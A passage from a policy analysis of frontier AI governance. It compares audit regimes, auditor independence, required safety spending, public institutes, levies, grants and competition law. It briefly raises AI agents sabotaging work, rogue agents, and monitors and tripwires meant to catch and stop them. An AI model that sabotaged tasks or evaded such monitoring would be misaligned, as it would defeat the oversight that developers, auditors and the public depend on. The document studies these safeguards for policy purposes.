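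The companies' public statements don't commit them to much either way. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). By signing it, the companies accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. In June, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had welcomed an order setting up voluntary government review of new models, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should come through democratic institutions. Anthropic has been the clearest about payment, saying it prefers pooled or government funding.

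### The designs compared

The table leaves out the two California bills because neither would have ordered developers to undergo an audit.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Whose licence is at risk | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | Nobody's | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general can seek fines for violations |
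| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | Nobody's | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Developer, from licensed bodies | Not stated, but the developer hires the verifier | The verifier's | Summary and redacted report; officials can challenge redactions | Developer must respond; imminent danger goes to the Commerce Secretary |
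| EU rules | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Not fixed for the developer's evaluator | Nobody's | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Commission can require changes, restrict the model or impose fines |
| White House Accord | Company | Not stated | Nobody's | Nothing required | Board committee oversees the fix |

None of these measures assigns an auditor to a developer and pays the auditor from a common pool. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the Gujarat reform because the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated the pollution auditors' readings. The bill would also charge large developers a fee to cover their registration. If Congress let the Under Secretary choose the verifiers and raised the fee to pay for their work, the bill would have most of the features of an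 assigned system.

### One finding, two auditors

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor its agents whenever they can reach the internet. An auditor finds that the monitor was off for nine days in March. The developer replies that the agents were on a test network, so the promise didn't apply, and asks the auditor to call the gap minor.

In the first version, the developer chose the auditor, pays it $2 million a year and can replace it next year. The auditor hopes to keep the contract for three more years, which would bring in $6 million. If calling the gap a material breach makes the auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose the client, doing so reduces its expected fees by $1.8 million. The fee does not depend on the audit's result, so the developer has broken no rule on payment.

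In the second version, a public body draws the auditor from a list and pays the auditor $2 million from a levy on all large developers. The developer has no say in next year's draw, so the auditor loses nothing by reporting that the breach is material.

But the assigned auditor might never have found the gap. Suppose the chosen auditor knows the company well and finds 80% of such gaps, but reports only half of those plainly. The public then gets a plain report on 40% of the gaps. If an assigned newcomer finds 60% and reports 95% of those plainly, the figure is 57%. At that reporting rate, the newcomer would do worse only if it found fewer than about 42% of the gaps. Longer assignments would help the newcomer find more, but would also raise the risk of capture.

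The penalty doesn't depend on who chose the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day can count as a separate violation, so nine days could cost the developer up to $9 million. In Illinois, a single first violation would cost at most $1 million. Under either law, the developer might redact details of the monitor on security grounds.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There may be too few auditors, as METR's small staff suggests. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by delaying the verifier requirement until a year after the government licenses the first verifier that can take on a client. It also lets verifiers subcontract specialist work and requires a yearly report on whether there are enough verifiers. The delay is sensible, but the requirement would never begin if nobody qualified. Virginia has instead asked officials to study whether licensed verifiers are feasible, according to DLA Piper.

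There are also no settled standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe. Illinois avoids the problem by using each company's own framework as the standard. The federal bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days, while each verifier would propose its own tests when applying for a licence. Letting verifiers propose tests allows methods to improve, but two licensed verifiers could hold similar companies to different standards, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Assigning verifiers to developers would prevent them from choosing on that basis, even before the standards were settled.

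Critics fear that audits would become box-ticking, and *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern. It proposes letting auditors choose their own measures and follow up unexpected problems instead of only confirming tests the company selected. Compliance audits are most at risk, since a company can have all its documents in order and still have a weak plan. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge the plan itself, but only at the very largest developers.

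Developers worry about leaks, with some reason after the theft of METR's access key. The federal bill would let them require compliance auditors to work on site and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to show later how it reached a conclusion. Technical methods for letting auditors test a model without seeing its secrets are at an early stage. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

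Cost is a weaker objection, because the thresholds exclude most companies. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it would cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. A company just above the federal threshold would have spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, so three annual audits at $1 million each would add 0.3%, plus staff time. The drawback of the thresholds is that a company below them could train a model large enough to count as frontier AI and have to publish a report on its risks, but not have to be audited.

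## Public institutes, pooled funds and required spending

An audit can show that a developer's safeguards are weak, but improving them takes research. A government could require developers to spend more on that research, employ its own scientists to do it, or collect money and give it to outside researchers. The choice affects both how much research gets done and who picks the questions.

### One third of the research budget

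The best-known proposal for a minimum level of spending came in October 2023 from Bengio, Hinton and 22 other AI experts. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

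They describe a third of the budget as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. That is true only if much of the rest goes to neither purpose, since safety would get half as much as capabilities if capabilities got all the rest. They give no calculation behind the figure, so it is better evidence of how urgent they think the problem is than of how much companies should spend.

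Under the proposal, a hypothetical developer, Alder, that spends $10bn a year on research and development would have to spend about $3.3bn on safety. A law based on the proposal would have to define safety research, and the table uses two definitions. The narrow one, from Delaney and colleagues' count of papers, covers technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse but excludes corrections to systems already in use and work on society's defences. The broad one covers everything on Bengio and colleagues' list of research problems, including unpredictable behaviour in new situations, bias, and tools for resisting AI-assisted attacks.

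| Alder's spending | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | $6.2bn | No | No |
| Making products more reliable in unfamiliar situations | $1.5bn | No | Yes |
| Training models on human feedback | $0.8bn | Yes | Yes |
| Tools that help customers resist AI-assisted hacking | $0.8bn | No | Yes |
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | $0.4bn | Yes | Yes |
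| Reducing bias | $0.3bn | No | Yes |
| **Total that counts** | | **$1.2bn (12%)** | **$3.8bn (38%)** |

With the same spending, Alder misses the target by $2.1bn under the narrow definition and passes easily under the broad one. If a regulator also excluded human feedback because customers pay for the results, Alder's share would fall to 4%. Under the broad definition, Alder could close its alignment, interpretability and testing teams, spend the money on capabilities, and still pass with 34%.

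The narrow definition also has drawbacks. Alder's spending on reducing bias, which harms people today, would not count, and the company would have to nearly triple its other safety spending when experienced researchers are scarce. Much of the new money would probably go on computing time. A law could set a separate minimum for each kind of work, so that companies couldn't substitute work on product reliability for alignment research, but companies and regulators would then argue over more categories.

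Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet if somebody builds it to a stated standard. For example, a government could promise $200m for a monitor that catches 95% of the sabotage attempts hidden in a secret test. Because it would be paying for a result, it wouldn't need to decide which of Alder's projects were safety research. But this works only where people can agree on a test in advance, and much of the research on future systems is an attempt to find out what to test.

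### Whose computing power?

A rule could instead require companies to devote a share of their computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to set minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or runs one for users, so part of such a rule would be easy to check. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and again raises the problem of defining safety research.

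Any extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If the developer triples safety's share to 15% by taking ten percentage points from capability research, that research slows to √(40/50), or about 89%, of its former speed. If it takes the ten points from customers, new models arrive on the original dates, but customers' share falls to 35%.

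Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research will eventually free. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of the freed power, and more if they could use less than that. The answer changes for a developer that already spends heavily on research. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, such a developer sacrifices less by taking the power from capability research, however much of the freed power customers could use.

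In the baseline, customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally get. If the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These figures are illustrative, like those in Gan's race model, and the finding about timing is more useful to a legislator. Early knowledge protects against every later danger, so a rule that let a company leave most of its safety work to the final year would lose much of the benefit. OpenAI's pledge of 20% over four years was vague enough to allow that delay.

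### Two public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before release, advises ministers, does its own research and funds other people's. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's yearly budget at about £66m and calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised another £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers three years, it adds £40m a year.

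The same budget gave £40m to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. After the Hugging Face attack, METR had to spend a week negotiating terms before it could begin work. A standing unit could avoid that delay, but it would still need a way to get records from a company that refused to share them.

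The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. That would pay about 20 people at the top salary METR has advertised, with nothing left for computing.

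Both institutes rely on companies to cooperate, because neither can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model or delay a launch. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can crash-test any car on the market. An institute can buy access to a released AI model, but by then the public is already using it, and the institute can't see the models a company keeps for itself.

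Some useful public research needs little permission, though. AISI compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which their developers run on their own servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

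Anyone who downloads a model can try to train its safeguards away. The result therefore suggests that a closed model's safeguards against use in hacking delay criminals by perhaps half a year, until they can get similar abilities elsewhere. Governments can use that estimate to decide how quickly to fix vulnerable systems. A public body is a good choice to make the estimate, because companies that sell closed models and companies that give models away each have a reason to prefer a particular answer.

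### When the government changes its mind

Public money removes the commercial motive but makes research depend on politicians. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

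In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

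There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre's silence means outsiders couldn't easily tell if someone had. Requiring CAISSI to publish its results within a fixed period, except for details that would help attackers, would protect its work better than moving its staff back to another building.

Congress may write the centre into law. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would do so and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hopes to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $100m a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current funding. Congress would still have to provide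 the money in separate spending laws.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner on it. The budget, managers and legal basis of a research programme that needs five years of steady work could therefore all change within one year. AISI has been steadier so far, but it is also part of a ministry, so ministers can change its priorities without a new law.

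AISI's independence from companies has limits too. Britain's new biosecurity programme will get £165m of public money for a laboratory that detects biological threats and for work on countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer it up to £200m worth of free use of their models, according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026). The companies' contribution could be larger than the government's at face value, though it costs them less than £200m. Relying on the companies matters less for research on detecting viruses than it would for research on whether their models are safe. But scientists who build their methods around donated models may find it hard to switch if the companies withdraw the offer.

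### Grants from companies and governments

Developers also jointly fund independent research through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Felstead lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No one member controls the Forum, so a researcher who embarrassed OpenAI would have less to fear than one who depended on OpenAI alone. But the members have common interests, and all six might prefer research on better monitors to research on whether governments should restrict the sale of AI agents.

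A fund could deal with this by letting outside scientists choose the projects and by publishing each grant, its size and the reviewers' names. Readers could then count how often it funded work that was awkward for the whole industry. Without these details, readers may know that the researchers are independent but can't check whether the people choosing the projects are.

The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, has more kinds of funder. Greenberg, in the technology news site Digit, quotes AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as saying that it brings together governments, industry, philanthropists and venture capital investors. The project offers researchers computing power as well as money. This is sensible because a university group that wants to test an alignment method on a large model is often shorter of computing power than of money for salaries. The mix of funders also helps the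 project survive if one of them leaves.

AISI says it has provided more than £15 million in grants. One earlier programme, the Challenge Fund, had £5 million to give in grants of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That would fund 25 projects at the maximum grant. A £200,000 grant could pay two or three researchers for a year but would not buy much frontier-scale computing.

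Individual companies also give grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered grants of up to $50,000 for research on open-weight models. The company pays in credits for Tinker, its own service for adapting models, so a grant can't cover salaries or payments to experiment participants. The grants also bring new users to Tinker.

Thinking Machines invites work on whether training a model on a narrow, harmful task makes it misbehave more generally, and on the worst damage an attacker could do with a released model. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect research like this, and paying outsiders may be one way to get it done. Applicants can suggest other topics, but a researcher who wanted to show that companies shouldn't release open-weight models at all might reasonably doubt that Thinking Machines would fund the work.

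Open-weight models also remove the access problem, because anyone can retrain them, examine their internal activity and publish the results without the developer's consent. Given AISI's comparison, findings about them may apply fairly well to frontier models. But researchers can't use them to learn what happened during a closed model's training or whether a company's internal monitors work.

### A levy

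Voluntary funds last only as long as companies want to pay, so another option is a levy that collects the money by law. This idea is much less developed than the others. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on ideal safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research.

A levy avoids Alder's argument about what counts as safety. The government taxes the company's whole research budget or its chips, and chooses the projects itself. A 3% levy on Alder's $10bn would raise $300m a year, more than three times AISI's regular budget. Chips are easier to count than research spending, and a company can't relabel them. But a tax on every chip would also fall on hospitals and universities, unless the law exempted small buyers.

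A levy could also replace company spending instead of adding to it. In the earlier invented disaster, a company stops paying for research once the total spent on work it can use reaches $3.5bn, so if a public fund provided $3bn of that, the company would add only $0.5bn. The public would be safer only if the fund spent more than the company would have spent without it.

Companies are less likely to cut their own safety research if the fund pays for different work. Delaney and colleagues want outside funders to back different approaches from the companies, so that society has several lines of defence if one fails. A university study of how several companies' agents might cause an accident together wouldn't give a company a reason to cut its work on training models with human feedback. A levy could also come with a minimum level of company spending, but that would bring back the argument over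 definitions.

### New organisations

Some people want to set up new bodies as well as fund existing ones. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments fund safety companies that never build frontier models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The companies would develop secure test environments, tools for understanding models, and tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves dangerously. Charters like those of central banks would protect them from daily politics, and scientists, ethicists and members of civil society would sit on their boards.

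The ban on building frontier models removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the proposal also gives these companies the power to audit developers, order fixes and block unsafe releases. A company that designed a tripwire would then decide whether models that use it are safe, and it might be slow to admit that the tripwire had failed. Separating the research from the certification would solve this, but the research company would lose its power over developers and more closely resemble a larger AISI.

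According to the proposal itself, developers recruit the best researchers, and safety work can overlap with work on capabilities. Central banks are also an imperfect model because their independence is easier to defend. They have a few agreed goals, such as stable prices, and everyone can see the inflation figures, while AI safety has no equivalent measure.

More independent nonprofits would be easier to start. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, argued for them in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He guessed that 2 to 20 times as many capable people wanted safety jobs as existing organisations could take, depending on how much training they would need first. He wanted funders to give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, which is at most $1.5m per group. If a group failed, its members could join a more successful one.

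Hobbhahn acknowledged his bias, since he had just founded such an organisation, and he based his estimate mostly on his impressions of hiring rounds. The estimate also seems to conflict with METR's complaint about a shortage of talent. Both could be right if there are many promising beginners but few people who can direct a project or challenge a developer's experts. Hobbhahn replied to this objection that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that many possible mentors stay at the large developers for the better pay and computing power. Apollo's history supports his argument, since three years later OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company.

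The money would buy less today. Hobbhahn's $300,000 had to cover a person's salary, computing and office, while METR has since advertised salaries of over $500,000. Funders should also remember his warning that OpenAI started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the biggest AI developers. A grant agreement could forbid a new group from training frontier models. Hobbhahn thought that any organisation with less than about $50m couldn't train them anyway, but the same lack of money also keeps small nonprofits from studying how frontier models learn to misbehave.

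### What competition law allows

Competition law affects any plan that needs developers to act together. Felstead sorts the legal worries in the United States into four kinds: agreements that restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or share sensitive commercial information. Until 2024, the two federal competition authorities had joint guidelines which recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit customers. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

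The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash is bad for both. They suggest that AI developers could share risk thresholds, verification methods and some evaluations, since these offer little advantage over a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so legal concerns haven't stopped all direct cooperation.

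An agreement on spending would be riskier. Suppose Alder and its main rival each promised to move $2.1bn from products to safety research. Their customers might get weaker models or pay more for them, and a competition authority could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output. If Congress required the same spending, each company would be obeying the law. Required spending and levies therefore carry less antitrust risk than a pact between companies, even when the sums are identical.

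If each member of a voluntary pooled fund paid in proportion to its research budget, the members could work out one another's plans from the contributions. An outside administrator could collect the figures and keep them confidential. Felstead would go further and have the government create legal protection for safety research, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. This protection would need clear limits, because companies could also use safety meetings to discuss launch dates.

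### From research to practice

The table compares the main options. In the last column, "no" means that a developer could read the research and ignore it.

| | Access to unreleased models | Computing power | Pay | Competition law | Must developers use the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required spending inside companies | Full | The developer's own | Company salaries | Little risk if a law sets the amount | No |
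| UK and US institutes | If companies agree | Public budgets and some company credits | Limited by public budgets | Little risk | No |
| AI Safety Fund | Not guaranteed | Depends on the grant | Depends on the grant | Members must not share sensitive plans | No |
| Alignment Project | Not guaranteed | Included | Depends on the grant | Little risk if a public body runs it | No |
| Thinking Machines' grants | No, but full use of open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits | Not covered | Little risk | No |
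| Research paid for by a levy | Only if the law provides it | Potentially large | Set by the fund | Little risk | Only if the law says so |
| Government safety companies | Through a legal right to audit | Public money | Must compete with developers | Little risk | Yes, under the proposal |
| New nonprofits | By invitation | Small, unless donated | Depends on donors | Little risk | No |

Of the three options, required spending gives researchers the best access and pay because the research stays inside the companies. For the same reason, it doesn't address the complaint that companies choose the questions and control what the public sees. A law could require a company to spend part of the money on outside research. If Alder had to give a tenth of its $3.3bn to researchers it didn't choose, they would receive $330m a year, but they would still need access to Alder's models to spend much of it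 well.

The proposal for government safety companies is the only one in the table that would force developers to act. Giving ordinary research that power would be dangerous, since early findings are often wrong and a method that works on one model may fail on another. A milder rule would require developers to respond publicly to findings. Suppose a university shows that Alder's monitor misses a third of sabotage attempts and publishes a better design. Alder would have 60 days to adopt the design, describe another fix or explain why the result doesn't apply to its systems. The FRONTIER Act already uses a similar procedure for verifiers' recommendations.

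Such a rule would also help funders see which research is useful. If developers often said that a method was too slow to run on millions of conversations, a fund could pay for faster versions. Repeated objections that outsiders had tested the wrong model would be a reason to give them access to the right one.
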